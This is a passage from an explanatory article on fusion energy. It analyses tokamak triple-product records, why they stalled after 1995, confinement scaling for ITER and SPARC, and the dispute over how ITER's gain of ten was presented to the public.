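Larger tokamaks with more heating cost more. Lister and Weisen put the price of a small tokamak with a plasma temperature of about 1 keV at 5 million euros, whereas JET needed the combined funds of the European Community, Sweden and Switzerland. Rimini's (2025) review of JET's 40 years of operation begins with the energy crisis of the early 1970s, when oil prices were rising and magnetic confinement had just made major progress.

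### The comparison with Moore's law

Fusion researchers often compare the growth of the triple product with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison was in print by 2005, when Lister and Weisen plotted tokamak results alongside chip densities and the energies of particle accelerators. They called the chart's timescale "somewhat arbitrary" because it dated tokamak results by when the experiments took place but accelerators by when physicists planned them. By their count, the triple product had risen a millionfold in the thirty years up to JET's deuterium–tritium experiments.

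Other estimates of the rise differ widely. FuseNet, a fusion education website, gives a factor of 10,000 in thirty years and also makes the comparison with chips. ITER gives a factor of 10,000 over sixty years for "key fusion plasma performance parameters". The millionfold rise implies a doubling every 1.5 years, FuseNet's figure every 2.3 years, and ITER's every 4.5 years. The result depends heavily on which machine the count starts with and whether it includes the years after new records stopped.

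In an interview in Griffith (2008), *On the road to Geneva ... once more*, the senior ITER scientist Valery Chuyanov said that confinement performance had improved about tenfold every ten years, a rate comparable to that of computer memory. But that is a doubling every three years, whereas Moore's law gives a 32-fold rise per decade. Over the fifty years that Chuyanov was describing, the total gains at these two rates differ by a factor of more than 300. His colleague David Campbell added that the plot had "sort of saturated".

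Zepf still made the comparison in 2022, writing in *Fusion Turns Up the Heat* that the number of transistors on a chip had grown nearly a millionfold in 50 years and that the triple product had grown just as fast over a similar period. The tokamak record was 2.4 × 10¹⁷ in 1972, and the highest tokamak value since is about 3,300 times that. Including laser experiments, which Zepf was writing about, the factor is about 70,000. A nearly millionfold rise is correct only for an earlier period, from ZETA in 1957 to TFTR in 1995.

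On average, the tokamak record for the triple product doubled slightly faster than Moore's law between 1969 and 1995. But most of the rise came in the first ten years, so the comparison wrongly suggests steady growth.

### Tritium in JET and TFTR

Tokamak teams ran nearly all their experiments, including JET's record shot of 2 November 1991, on ordinary hydrogen or deuterium. Tritium is radioactive, and the neutrons from deuterium–tritium fusion make the machine radioactive too, which complicates repairs. Deuterium plasmas are good enough for studying heat losses, but they release very little fusion energy.

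A week after its record shot, JET ran with some tritium for the first time, about a tenth of the fuel. It was the first controlled release of deuterium–tritium fusion power. TFTR followed with a longer series of tritium experiments from December 1993 to 1997, and JET returned to tritium in 1997. Wurzel and Hsu list these results, in which the gain is the peak fusion power divided by the heating power entering the vacuum vessel at that moment:

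| Date | Tokamak | Heating power (MW) | Fusion power (MW) | Scientific gain | Triple product (keV s per m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1991 | JET | 14 | 1.7 | 0.12 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 27 May 1994 | TFTR | 34 | 9.3 | 0.28 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 November 1994 | TFTR | 40 | 11 | 0.27 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 17 February 1995 | TFTR | 17 | 2.8 | 0.16 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 31 October 1997 | JET | 26 | 16 | 0.63 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |

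JET's 1997 experiments used equal amounts of deuterium and tritium, according to Physics World's *JET sets fusion record*. They produced 12.9 megawatts of fusion power on 22 September, 60% of the input power, and 16 megawatts five weeks later. The 16-megawatt result remains the highest gain in any tokamak.

The gain of 0.63 was a brief peak. Physics World's *Fusion energy record smashed by Joint European Torus facility* reports that the 16 megawatts lasted about 0.15 seconds, less than a third of the plasma's energy confinement time of 0.51 seconds. The same article gives a total of 22 megajoules over five seconds, an average of 4.4 megawatts. Wurzel and Hsu list 14 megajoules for the shot with the record peak, so the 22 megajoules probably came from a longer shot at lower power.

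Published gains for the 16-megawatt peak range from 0.62 to 0.67, depending on whether the author counts 24, 25 or 26 megawatts of heating.

### A record triple product with a gain of 0.16

A TFTR shot in February 1995 holds the tokamak record for the triple product, but JET's best shot, in 1997, had four times its gain. The JET shot does not appear on Wurzel and Hsu's chart of record triple products because its triple product of 4.7 × 10²⁰ was not a record. Their 2025 paper adds a separate chart of scientific gain, on which the JET shot ranks first among tokamaks.

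Wurzel and Hsu attribute the mismatch to TFTR's ion temperature, which was 43 keV, against 28 keV in JET. The Lawson parameters of the two shots were almost the same, 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and 1.7 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre, so TFTR's higher triple product came mostly from its higher temperature. Heating a plasma from 28 to 43 keV takes about 54% more energy, but the reactivity rises by only about 30%. Wurzel and Hsu expect a higher triple product to mean a higher gain only between about 10 and 30 keV.

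Temperature explains only part of the gap. With the central values of the two shots, the formula for a uniform plasma gives both a fuel gain of about 0.6, which is close to the gain measured at JET and nearly four times the gain measured at TFTR. High temperature explains why TFTR's larger triple product brought no advantage, but something else must have made its gain so much lower.

The centre of TFTR's plasma had almost the same ion temperature and density in May 1994 as in February 1995, but the machine produced 9.3 megawatts of fusion power in May 1994 and 2.8 in February 1995. The heating power was twice as high in May 1994. The triple product describes the centre, while fusion power also depends on how far the hot region extends and on the mixture of deuterium and tritium. It depends on the heating beams too, because some of the fast nuclei they inject fuse before they slow down. Reactions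 of this kind misled ZETA's team in 1957. In a tokamak they count towards the measured gain but not towards the triple product.

### How researchers work out a triple product

To calculate the triple product, experimenters measure or infer three quantities and multiply them, making choices at each step. Wurzel and Hsu require all three values to come from the same shot, or from several shots that closely reproduce one another, which rules out combining the highest temperature from one shot with the longest energy confinement time from another. Where the data allow, they also take the values at a single moment during a steady stretch of the shot.

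They use values from the centre of the plasma, because publications report these more often than averages. When a paper gives only averages for a tokamak, they multiply the temperature by 2 and the density by 1.5, so the triple product comes out three times higher at the centre than on average. Central values should therefore be compared with a threshold that allows for this difference. In a realistic tokamak plasma, which is hotter in the middle, a scientific gain of 1 requires a triple product of about 10²¹, with the centre at 20 to 27 keV. The lower figure of 4.6 × 10²⁰ at 14 keV is for a fuel gain of 1 in a uniform plasma. TFTR's 7.9 × 10²⁰ is above that figure, but TFTR did not reach breakeven.

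Fusion depends on the temperature of the ions, which can be very different from that of the electrons. The well-known 1 keV figure for T-3 was the electron temperature. Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* points out that the ions were at about 0.3 keV, and that using the electron temperature would have made T-3's triple product 3.5 times higher. Electron density also overstates the amount of fuel, because each impurity nucleus brings several electrons with it. Using it instead of the ion density would raise JET's 1997 triple product by 24% and TFTR's record by 29%.

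The choice of energy confinement time can make a larger difference if the plasma is still warming up. The teams at JET and JT-60, Japan's large tokamak, subtract the power that goes into warming the plasma from the heating power, which gives a longer time. Wurzel and Hsu divide the plasma's heat content by the full heating power, as TFTR's team did, so that a fuel gain of 1 means the same thing for every machine.

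For JET's record shot of 1991, Fusion Energy Base lists an energy confinement time of 1.2 seconds and a triple product of 9.2 × 10²⁰. Wurzel and Hsu use 0.8 seconds and get 6.1 × 10²⁰. If the sources differ only in whether they subtract the power still warming the plasma from the total heating power, that power was about a third of the total. The higher triple product would put JET above TFTR's record, although TFTR's would also rise under the same method.

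This probably explains why sources disagree about which machine holds the record. ITER's history credits JT-60 with the highest triple product of any device to date, without giving a value. Wurzel and Hsu's highest value for JT-60U, the upgraded version of the machine, is 5.6 × 10²⁰, well below TFTR's record. Estimates made with a single method can also change when old data are revised. After their earlier survey, Wurzel and Hsu cut Alcator C's density from 2 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²¹ per cubic metre and its triple product from 1.6 × 10²⁰ to 1.2 × 10²⁰. With the older triple product, the doubling time after 1984 would be 4.7 years instead of 4, so the slowdown appears with either figure.

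### JT-60U's equivalent gain

In 1998 the JT-60U team reported an "equivalent" gain of about 1.25, about twice JET's best. JT-60U never used tritium, so the team measured a deuterium plasma and calculated how much fusion power it would have produced if half the fuel had been tritium.

The calculation multiplies by a large factor. In October 1992, before it used tritium, TFTR produced 65 kilowatts of fusion power from 31 megawatts of heating. In May 1994, with tritium and 34 megawatts of heating, it produced 9.3 megawatts, over 140 times as much. Physicists know the reactivities well, so such a large factor is reasonable if the plasma keeps the same density, temperature and energy confinement time when tritium replaces half the deuterium, as the extrapolation assumes.

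It also assumes that the helium nuclei do not harm the plasma's performance. A deuterium–tritium plasma makes many more fast helium nuclei than a deuterium plasma does, and Lister and Weisen note that fast particles can calm some instabilities and set off others. The new instabilities could drive heat and helium out of the plasma and reduce the fusion power. A deuterium experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

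The gain also depends on how it is defined. The method that Wurzel and Hsu attribute to JET and JT-60 divides the fusion power by the heating power minus the power that warms the plasma, which makes the gain larger. If 30 megawatts of heating produced 15 megawatts of fusion while 10 megawatts went into warming the plasma, the gain would be 0.5 by the ordinary definition and 0.75 by this one. With this method, a gain of 1 does not necessarily mean breakeven.

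Wurzel and Hsu count only fusion energy that an experiment released, so their chart of gains omits JT-60U. Its best triple product, from 1998, is a little over half the value of about 10²¹ that they associate with a scientific gain of 1. Their threshold is for a typical tokamak, and JT-60U's plasma may have done better. However, no tokamak has yet tested JT-60U's projected gain of 1.25 with tritium.

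## Since 1997: why the magnetic-confinement record has stood still

The tokamak record for the triple product is still the 7.9 × 10²⁰ keV s per cubic metre that TFTR reached in February 1995. T-3 reached 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in 1969, and ignition in a uniform plasma takes at least 2.9 × 10²¹, which is about 145,000 times as much, or 17 doublings. Tokamaks made 15 of those doublings in the 26 years to 1995 and none in the almost 32 years since. If the record had kept doubling every four years, as it did from 1984 to 1995, a tokamak would have reached 2.9 × 10²¹ in about 2002. The best tokamak shot of this century in the tables of Wurzel and Hsu is JET's 2.2 × 10²⁰ in 2021, a little over a quarter of TFTR's value.

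Seventeen doublings is a slightly generous count, because 2.9 × 10²¹ applies to a uniform plasma. A real tokamak needs roughly twice that value at its centre, so there is about one more doubling to make.

The stall is also particular to tokamaks. A stellarator is another ring-shaped magnetic device, but its twisted coils produce the whole field, so it needs no current in the plasma. The best stellarator triple product rose from 8.6 × 10¹⁷ in 1980 to 1.5 × 10¹⁹ in 2002 and 6.2 × 10¹⁹ in 2017, still less than a tenth of TFTR's. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico that crushes a magnetised cylinder of fuel, has passed 10²¹. But it holds its fuel mainly by inertia, and at 2.6 keV the fuel was too cold for that triple product to correspond to breakeven. *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain*, an American Physical Society summary of Wurzel's work,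 describes growth after the 1990s as less steady.

The missing doublings matter more than their number suggests, because gain rises faster with the triple product as a plasma nears ignition. In a uniform plasma at 14 keV, a fuel gain of 0.1 requires a triple product of about 5 × 10¹⁹, a gain of 1 requires 4.6 × 10²⁰, a gain of 10 requires 1.9 × 10²¹ and ignition requires 2.9 × 10²¹. The first tenfold rise in gain therefore requires a more than eightfold rise in the triple product, and the next requires a fourfold rise. Going from a gain of 10 to ignition requires only a 50% rise, because the helium nuclei supply a growing share of the heating. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Fourth step on the path to fusion energy* makes the same point from the chart, where the lines for higher gains lie closer together. The record stopped rising just before the range in which modest improvements in the triple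 product would have raised the gain most.

### What the next machine had to be

Of the formulas that designers use to predict a new tokamak's energy confinement time, the standard one is IPB98(y,2), which an international group fitted in 1998 to measurements from tokamaks in high-confinement mode:

*τ*ᴇ = 0.0562 × *I*⁰·⁹³ × *B*⁰·¹⁵ × *n*⁰·⁴¹ × *P*⁻⁰·⁶⁹ × *R*¹·⁹⁷ × *κ*⁰·⁷⁸ × *ε*⁰·⁵⁸ × *M*⁰·¹⁹

*I* is the plasma current in millions of amps, *B* the magnetic field in tesla and *n* the density in units of 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre. *P* is the rate at which the plasma loses heat, in megawatts, which in a steady plasma roughly equals the heating power. *R* is the distance in metres from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma. *κ* and *ε* describe the plasma's shape, and *M* is the average mass of the fuel nuclei. With ITER's design values, including 15 million amps, 5.3 tesla,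 a radius of 6.2 metres and 87 megawatts of lost heat, the formula gives 3.6 seconds, close to the 3.7 that Wurzel and Hsu list.

Heating power has a negative exponent because stronger heating causes more turbulence. Doubling the power makes the plasma keep its heat for only 62% as long, so the heat it contains rises by 24%.

The effect on the triple product is worse. The plasma's heat content is 3*nT* times its volume *V*, and it also equals the heating power times the energy confinement time. Setting the two equal and multiplying by *τ*ᴇ gives

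*nTτ*ᴇ = *P* × *τ*ᴇ² / 3*V*

For JET's best shot of 1997, with 26 megawatts, 0.51 seconds and about 90 cubic metres, the right-hand side comes to 1.6 × 10²⁰ keV s per cubic metre. Multiplying this whole-plasma average by the usual factor of three for central values gives 4.7 × 10²⁰, which matches the tables. If the fitted formula replaces *τ*ᴇ, the heating power appears both directly and through *τ*ᴇ, which is squared, so its overall exponent is 1 − 1.38 = −0.38. Doubling the heating therefore lowers the triple product by about a quarter. A cold plasma needs strong heating to reach a useful temperature, but once JET, TFTR and JT-60U had plasmas well above 14 keV, more power could not be expected to raise their triple products.

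Size and magnetic field are what remain. The field's own exponent is only 0.15, but a stronger field also allows more current. If the current is too large for the field, the plasma kinks and hits the wall, and for a plasma of a given shape the largest safe current is proportional to *B* × *R*. The density also has a limit, which is proportional to the current divided by the area of the cross-section, or to *B*/*R*. A designer who pushes both to the same fraction of their limits gets, at a given heating power,

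*nTτ*ᴇ ∝ *B*³ × *R*²

approximately. Doubling the size of a tokamak should raise its triple product about fourfold, and doubling its field should raise it about eightfold.

Under this rule, a larger machine or a stronger field could end the stall, and engineers are building both. ITER's radius is about twice JET's and its field is 1.5 times as strong, which gives a factor of about 15. SPARC, the tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, has a radius of 1.85 metres against JET's 3, but its field of 12.2 tesla is 3.5 times JET's, which gives a factor of about 16. The projections in Wurzel and Hsu's table are 16 times higher for ITER and 13 times higher for SPARC than the result of JET's 1997 shot. The close agreement is partly luck, since the rule leaves out differences in heating and shape.

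Both ways are expensive. ITER's plasma will fill about 830 cubic metres, roughly nine times the volume of JET's, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives the volume inside its vacuum vessel as 1,400 cubic metres. SPARC's plasma will fill only about 20 cubic metres, but it needs magnets that nobody could make in the 1990s. The field at a coil's windings is about twice the field in the plasma, and the superconductors available then stop working at the strength SPARC requires. Copper coils can reach strong fields, but they overheat within seconds. Shankland reports that the company building SPARC successfully tested its first large magnet made from a newer, high-temperature superconductor in 2021, that a different type followed in 2024, and that engineers had tested 13 of SPARC's production magnets by August 2026. According to the company's chief science officer, magnets were the main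 doubt among the plasma physicists who reviewed the early design.

Alcator C-Mod, an older machine at MIT, had already shown that a strong magnetic field can produce high plasma pressure in a small volume. On 30 September 2016, its last day of operation, it set a record for plasma pressure with a plasma of about one cubic metre. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) traces CFS's approach back to that run. The day's best triple product was 7.4 × 10¹⁹, almost a tenth of TFTR's record in a small fraction of the volume.

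The results of the 1990s also fit a limit set by size and field. TFTR, JET and JT-60U had different shapes and heating systems, and their separate teams each spent years trying to raise performance. Their best triple products were 7.9, 6.1 and 5.6 × 10²⁰. If one team had failed to find the right settings, the results would probably have been further apart.

### Closures, budgets and ITER's dates

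The next machine had to be larger or have a stronger field, and it took more than thirty years partly because money was short. TFTR's designers had planned a successor, a compact tokamak with a strong field and copper coils called the Burning Plasma Experiment, but the US government cancelled it in 1991. Congress then cut the fusion budget by about a third for 1996, and TFTR closed in 1997. JT-60U closed in 2008 and JET in December 2023.

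The closures took away few chances of a record. JET ran for 26 years after its best shot, twice with tritium, and JT-60U ran for ten years after its best triple product without improving on it. Physicists lacked a replacement. Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States had been designing one together since the 1980s, and Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* dates the idea to 1985. A 1998 design had a radius of about 8 metres and was meant to reach ignition. The partners found it too expensive, and by 2001 engineers had drawn up the present ITER design, with about half the cost and a target gain of 10. The partners chose a site in France in 2005.

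Construction then fell behind. ITER (2024) compared the schedule it had adopted in 2016 with its new one:

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma, a brief test at low energy | 2025 | dropped |
| Start of research operation | after further assembly | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium–deuterium fusion | about 2035 | 2035 |
| Deuterium–tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

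Headlines reported that ITER had been delayed by almost a decade, from 2025 to 2034. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that the organisation disputed this comparison because the old first plasma would have carried only 100,000 amps, while the new research phase will start with a machine able to carry 15 million. The objection is fair, although it also suits ITER. For the triple product, the relevant delay is between three and four years, because a 100,000-amp plasma would never have come near a record.

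Becoulet, a senior scientist at ITER, listed the causes of ITER's delays on a slide: late deliveries of parts such as the vacuum vessel, quality problems, trouble with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. The director general, Pietro Barabaschi, called the old planning "too optimistic" at a press conference, according to Science Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. None of these causes concerns plasma physics, so they delayed the test of what a larger machine can do but are not evidence about whether the formula is right.

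Limited funding therefore explains how long the stall lasted better than why it happened. More money could have built an ITER-sized machine in the 2000s, or a compact copper one earlier, but it could not have bought SPARC's magnets or made JET, at its existing size and field, perform like ITER or SPARC.

### Longer pulses and metal walls

After 1997 most tokamak teams pursued goals other than a record peak. A power plant has to keep its plasma going for hours or indefinitely, carry the exhaust heat away without melting anything, and use walls that survive for years. The machines of the 1990s had done little of this. JET, for example, had produced its 16 megawatts of fusion power for only about 0.15 seconds.

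Wall material shows how these aims can work against the triple product. Carbon walls had suited the record shots because carbon does not melt and small amounts of it do little harm in the plasma. But carbon also traps tritium, which a power plant must not lose, so JET restarted in 2011 with beryllium and tungsten walls instead. Tungsten withstands heat well, but a tungsten atom that gets into the plasma radiates far more than a carbon atom, so operators puff gas in at the edge to keep it out. The gas cools the edge, and JET's plasmas at first held heat less well than they had with carbon walls. ITER has since replaced the beryllium in its plan with tungsten. "You will not find a fusion reactor project that plans to use beryllium," its director general says in ITER's *Press conference*.

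JET used tritium again in 2021 and 2023. One shot in 2021 released 59 megajoules of fusion energy and one in 2023 released 69, about three times the 22 megajoules of JET's longer shot in 1997. The gains were 0.33 and 0.37, little more than half the peak of 0.63. But the 2021 shot held about 10 megawatts for five seconds, while the long 1997 shot averaged 4.4 megawatts over the same length of time. Wurzel and Hsu note that the campaigns were meant to show long pulses and develop ways of running ITER, not to set records for gain or triple product.

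Even so, the triple products were low. Two other shots in the campaigns have published data, and they reached 2.2 × 10²⁰ in 2021 and 1.4 × 10²⁰ in 2023. Both had a slightly higher Lawson parameter than the best shot of 1997, about 2 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre against 1.7 × 10¹⁹. Their triple products were lower because their temperatures were lower, at 11 keV in 2021 and about 7 keV in 2023, compared with 28 keV in 1997.

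JET's gain appears to have risen between 2021 and 2023 while its triple product fell, partly because the figures come from different shots and partly because of how JET produced its energy. For the 59-megajoule shot, the team filled the machine with about 85% tritium and heated it with deuterium beams, so most of the reactions took place between fast beam nuclei and the tritium they hit. The energy was measured correctly, but the triple product leaves out this kind of fusion, which would contribute little in a machine the size of ITER, where the hot plasma has to produce nearly all of the power.

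Other machines ran for much longer. In January 2025 EAST sustained a high-confinement plasma for 1,066 seconds, and in February WEST, a French tokamak with tungsten walls, held a plasma for 1,337 seconds with 2 megawatts of heating. These plasmas were far from fusion conditions. The highest triple product Wurzel and Hsu list for EAST, from 2015, is 9.6 × 10¹⁸, about an eightieth of TFTR's.

The change of aims explains why JET's results this century are below its own from the 1990s. It does not explain why nobody passed 7.9 × 10²⁰, because JT-60U's team was still trying to improve performance in 1998 and came no closer. In the older machines, a team trying for a record would probably have matched the 1990s results and improved on them by a few per cent.

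### A triple product with a duration attached

On 22 May 2025 the team at Wendelstein 7-X, a stellarator in Germany with superconducting coils, held a high triple product for 43 seconds. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, which runs the machine, announced this as a world record for long plasmas. The triple product was lower than TFTR, JET and JT-60U had reached in the 1990s, so it did not end the stall described above, which concerns the highest value reached for any duration.

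An ordinary triple product measures the best moment of a shot, regardless of how long the plasma lasted. A sustained triple product has two parts, the value and how long the plasma held it, so there is no single way to rank results. TFTR's plasma had the higher value, but Wendelstein 7-X's lasted far longer. A record for the sustained triple product therefore depends on the minimum duration chosen, and a different minimum can produce a different winner. Multiplying the value by the duration would not solve this, because a plasma with a low triple product could rank first by lasting long enough.

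The duration matters because some problems take time to appear. Heat passes through a plasma in one energy confinement time, which was 0.22 seconds in the best Wendelstein 7-X shot of 2017. At that confinement time, 43 seconds is about 200 times as long. In a tokamak, the current takes longer than the heat to settle into its final pattern, from seconds in a small machine to minutes in ITER, and a plasma that is stable at first can become unstable as the current settles. The walls may need minutes to reach a steady temperature, and erosion builds up over hours.

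Lawson's calculation sets a target for the triple product but not for how long a machine must sustain it, which depends on the kind of plant engineers want to build. A stellarator could in principle run continuously, while a tokamak that drives its current with a transformer must stop and restart. Sustained triple products are therefore a good sign that a machine can do what a plant must do, but they cannot be read off the same chart as the distance to ignition.

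### SPARC and ITER in late 2026

Wurzel and Hsu list projected peak values for both machines:

| | Temperature (keV) | Density (10¹⁹ per m³) | Energy confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s per m³) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 20 | 40 | 0.77 | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 2027 |
| ITER | 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 2039 |

SPARC's projected triple product would be almost eight times TFTR's record, or three doublings, and ITER's more than nine times. Both projections are over twice the ignition minimum of 2.9 × 10²¹, but the designers of both machines promise a gain of about 10 and not ignition. This is because the projections would be roughly a third as large when averaged over the plasma, about 2.1 and 2.5 × 10²¹, and because ignition requires a higher triple product at 20 keV than at 14 keV.

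Wurzel and Hsu used the projections as the top of a range and each experiment's official mission as the bottom, which is a fuel gain of 2 for SPARC and 10 for ITER. The gain SPARC's designers calculate is well above the gain they have committed to demonstrating.

SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems originally planned to start in 2025, is close to starting. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reported in August that the company was finishing assembly and expected 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power. Later that month Shankland wrote that SPARC would begin operating "in coming months", with a simple first plasma and then pulses of gradually higher power. The operators can reach a gain above 1 either at the full 12.2 tesla with the plasma in its ordinary state, or at a weaker field with the plasma in high-confinement mode.

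ITER's assembly is six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, according to ITER, as relayed by 观察者网 in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026). It was already almost six months ahead when the sixth of the tokamak's nine modules was installed in July. Crews installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to 罗 (2026), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*. ITER expects to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027 and then weld the vacuum vessel into a closed ring. Deuterium–tritium operation is still planned for 2039, 44 years after TFTR's record.

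### If SPARC runs as designed

Under all three explanations, SPARC should set a new record if it works, so a record alone would not show which is right. The size of the jump would be more informative. If size and field set the limit, SPARC should reach a confinement time near 0.77 seconds and a triple product near 6 × 10²¹ at full field and current, and the record should then level off until someone builds another machine. At a given heating power, the triple product varies with the square of the confinement time, so a time 30% shorter would halve it. That would still be about four times TFTR's record. A much worse result at full field would cast serious doubt on the formula and on ITER's projection, which relies on it. It could mean, for example, that large numbers of fast helium nuclei disturb the plasma in ways that no earlier tokamak could reveal.

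If a company founded in 2018, with 4 billion dollars raised by August 2026, beat ITER, an international project that began in 1985, that would be evidence that money and organisation caused most of the delay. Some of the company's speed would come from magnets that ITER's engineers could not have ordered when they fixed their design. Some would come from physics already learned on publicly funded tokamaks, so the comparison would slightly overstate the advantage of private money.

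If changed aims were the main reason the record has stood still, SPARC's success would prove less than it seemed to, because SPARC has a new field strength as well as a new aim. A fair test would need an old machine to aim for peak values again, and the three that came closest have closed. Long-pulse work would also be as necessary as before, because a power plant would have to run for months, while SPARC's designers plan to hold its full-power plasmas for about 10 seconds and ITER's plan for 400.

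## Scientific, wall-plug and engineering gain, and the dispute over ITER's factor of ten

ITER is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of plasma heating. That would be a scientific gain of 10, against a tokamak record of 0.63. Many journalists and politicians wrongly took the target to mean that ITER would produce ten times the power it takes to run. Scientific gain counts only the heating power put into the plasma and the fusion power that comes out, not the electricity the whole machine uses or could generate. During a pulse, ITER will draw roughly 300 megawatts of electricity, and if engineers connected it to turbines it would generate about 220.

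### How "ten times" reached the public

*The ITER Power Amplification Myth* (Krivit 2017) set out the complaint. Steven Krivit, who edits the website New Energy Times, had made the mistake himself in 2004, when he wrote that JET had generated 60% of the power it consumed. He later asked JET's press office how much electricity the machine drew during its record shot. The answer was at least 700 megawatts, and the shot produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, about 2% of that.

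Krivit then collected statements about ITER. The *New York Times* wrote in 2017 that ITER would produce about ten times more power than it consumes. *Nature* had written in 2016 that it would produce about 500 megawatts of electricity, although ITER will make only heat and send it to cooling towers. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which ran TFTR, made the same mistaken tenfold claim in a press release, and EUROfusion made it on its website.

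The ITER designers' final report of 2001 specified 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power "with the injection of 50 MW of auxiliary power" (quoted in Krivit, 2018, *ITER Power Values*). Auxiliary power here means heat that enters the plasma from outside. ITER's publicity later dropped this qualification. A page it prepared for a congress in 2013 gave the goal as "to deliver ten times the power it consumes". In early 2016, ITER's home page offered 500 MW "for 50 MW of input power" and called the machine "the first fusion device to create net energy".

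Krivit calls this deception, and in places a fraud or a hoax, but his own interviews are at least as much evidence of habit. He wrote to the 20 members of the committee that advises the US government on fusion, and none of the six who replied knew how much electricity JET used. One called it an "extraneous" quantity. A former head of communications at ITER did not know that the 50 megawatts were heat, not electricity. People like these are unlikely to be hiding a number they never think about, though this does not excuse anything ITER published after Krivit raised the matter.

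### How much electricity ITER will draw

ITER's *Power supply* gives the electricity demand of the plant and its facilities as a minimum of 110 megawatts and up to 620 for peaks of 30 seconds. Neither figure is for a steady plasma at full fusion power. Krivit writes that he asked ITER's spokesman, Laban Coblentz, three times for the demand under those conditions without getting the figure, and then asked three physicists.

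Daniel Jassby, formerly of the Princeton laboratory, estimated that ITER would need about 300 megawatts of electricity. About 100 would run the refrigerators, pumps and other systems that never switch off, and about 200 would heat the plasma and control the magnets. Hartmut Zohm of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics estimated 330 megawatts, with 80 for the magnets, 150 for the heating and 100 for everything else. Steven Cowley, who had led Britain's fusion laboratory, said over 300. Five years earlier, Arnoux (2012) had written in *Feeding the beast*, an article in ITER's own newsletter, that the French tokamak Tore Supra needed up to 100 megawatts per shot and that ITER would need three to four times more.

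The lowest estimate of ITER's power consumption during a pulse, about 200 megawatts, comes from the website of Japan's JT-60 group. The group assumed that reactions in the surrounding materials would add 20% to the fusion power and that turbines would turn a third of the heat into electricity, which would also yield about 200 megawatts. It concluded that ITER was "about equivalent to a zero (net) power reactor". According to Krivit, the group's was the only official website to say so this clearly before 2017.

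So 300 is a reasonable working figure, and it could be wrong by 100 either way.

### ITER's reply and the new wording

ITER responded within weeks with *The Tao of Q* (Coblentz, 2017), which argued that scientific gain is the right measure because ITER's purpose is to study a burning plasma, one in which the helium nuclei supply more heat than the outside systems do. The nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at a scientific gain of 10 they supply two units of heat for every unit from outside, or two-thirds of the total. At a gain of 5 they supply half, and in JET's best shot they supplied about 11%. The plant's electricity use does not affect this share, so Coblentz is right to leave it out when considering the physics.

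He also explained that the designers stopped at 10 because a larger machine or a stronger field would have cost more. They left out the turbines, he said, because an experimental machine runs in occasional pulses and generating equipment would have stood idle most of the time. In correspondence with Krivit, he called the gain of the whole reactor "completely irrelevant to the success of ITER".

None of this answers the complaint that the public had been told something else. A reader who wants to know how far away fusion power is needs a figure for the whole plant. The article doesn't give one, although the JT-60 group had explained both balances in four paragraphs.

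The wording changed slowly. In November 2017, Krivit (2017) reported that ITER had corrected most of the statements on its website without announcing it. *Misleading ITER Fusion Reactor Power Claims by European Public Agencies* (Krivit, 2019), an open letter to a European commissioner, shows that the corrections were incomplete. ITER's home page now used the phrase "input heating power" but still promised net energy. Another page defined "net energy" only in a note that appeared when a reader moved the mouse over the words. When assembly began in 2020, ITER said in a release, which SciTechDaily reprinted, that the machine's heat would translate to about 200 megawatts of electricity, enough for about 200,000 homes. That figure did not subtract the electricity the machine itself would use.

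The confusion continued after these edits. A columnist in CleanTechnica's *Breaking News* (2021) found it hard to believe that such an expensive project was not meant to produce surplus energy, and had to look into it. The same month, Krivit (2021), in *ITER Organization Concedes Reactor Is Not Designed for Net Power Production*, reported that ITER had confirmed this. In a January 2023 letter to Physics Today, Krivit wrote that ITER had explained the distinction badly "until only recently", implying that its explanations had improved.

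Today ITER promises "net energy gain across the plasma" and adds that the plant as a whole is inefficient, because it has redundant systems and an exceptional number of instruments. ITER's *FAQs* still mistakenly describe the 50 megawatts as power injected "in the systems that heat the plasma". Those systems will deliver 50 megawatts to the plasma, but they will need roughly 125 to 150 megawatts of electricity.

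### Four boundaries

Each of the four common gains is energy out divided by energy in, but the boundary around the machine that defines "out" and "in" differs.

Fuel gain is the fusion energy divided by the heat that the fuel absorbs. Scientific gain divides the fusion energy by all the heating energy that crosses the wall of the vacuum vessel or, for a laser, reaches the surface of the target. This includes energy that the fuel doesn't absorb, such as a beam that passes straight through the plasma or laser light that bounces off the target. Wall-plug gain divides the fusion energy by the electricity the facility draws, and engineering gain divides the electricity generated by the electricity drawn. The values for ITER below assume a draw of 300 megawatts and hypothetical turbines that convert 40% of the heat into electricity.

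| Gain | Energy out | Energy in | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | fusion energy | heating the fuel absorbs | about 11 |
| Scientific | fusion energy | heating delivered to the plasma or target | 10 |
| Wall-plug | fusion energy | electricity drawn to run the machine | about 1.7 |
| Engineering | electricity left over for the grid | electricity the plant feeds back to itself | about −0.27 |

A fixed fraction links fuel gain to scientific gain:

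scientific gain = fraction absorbed × fuel gain

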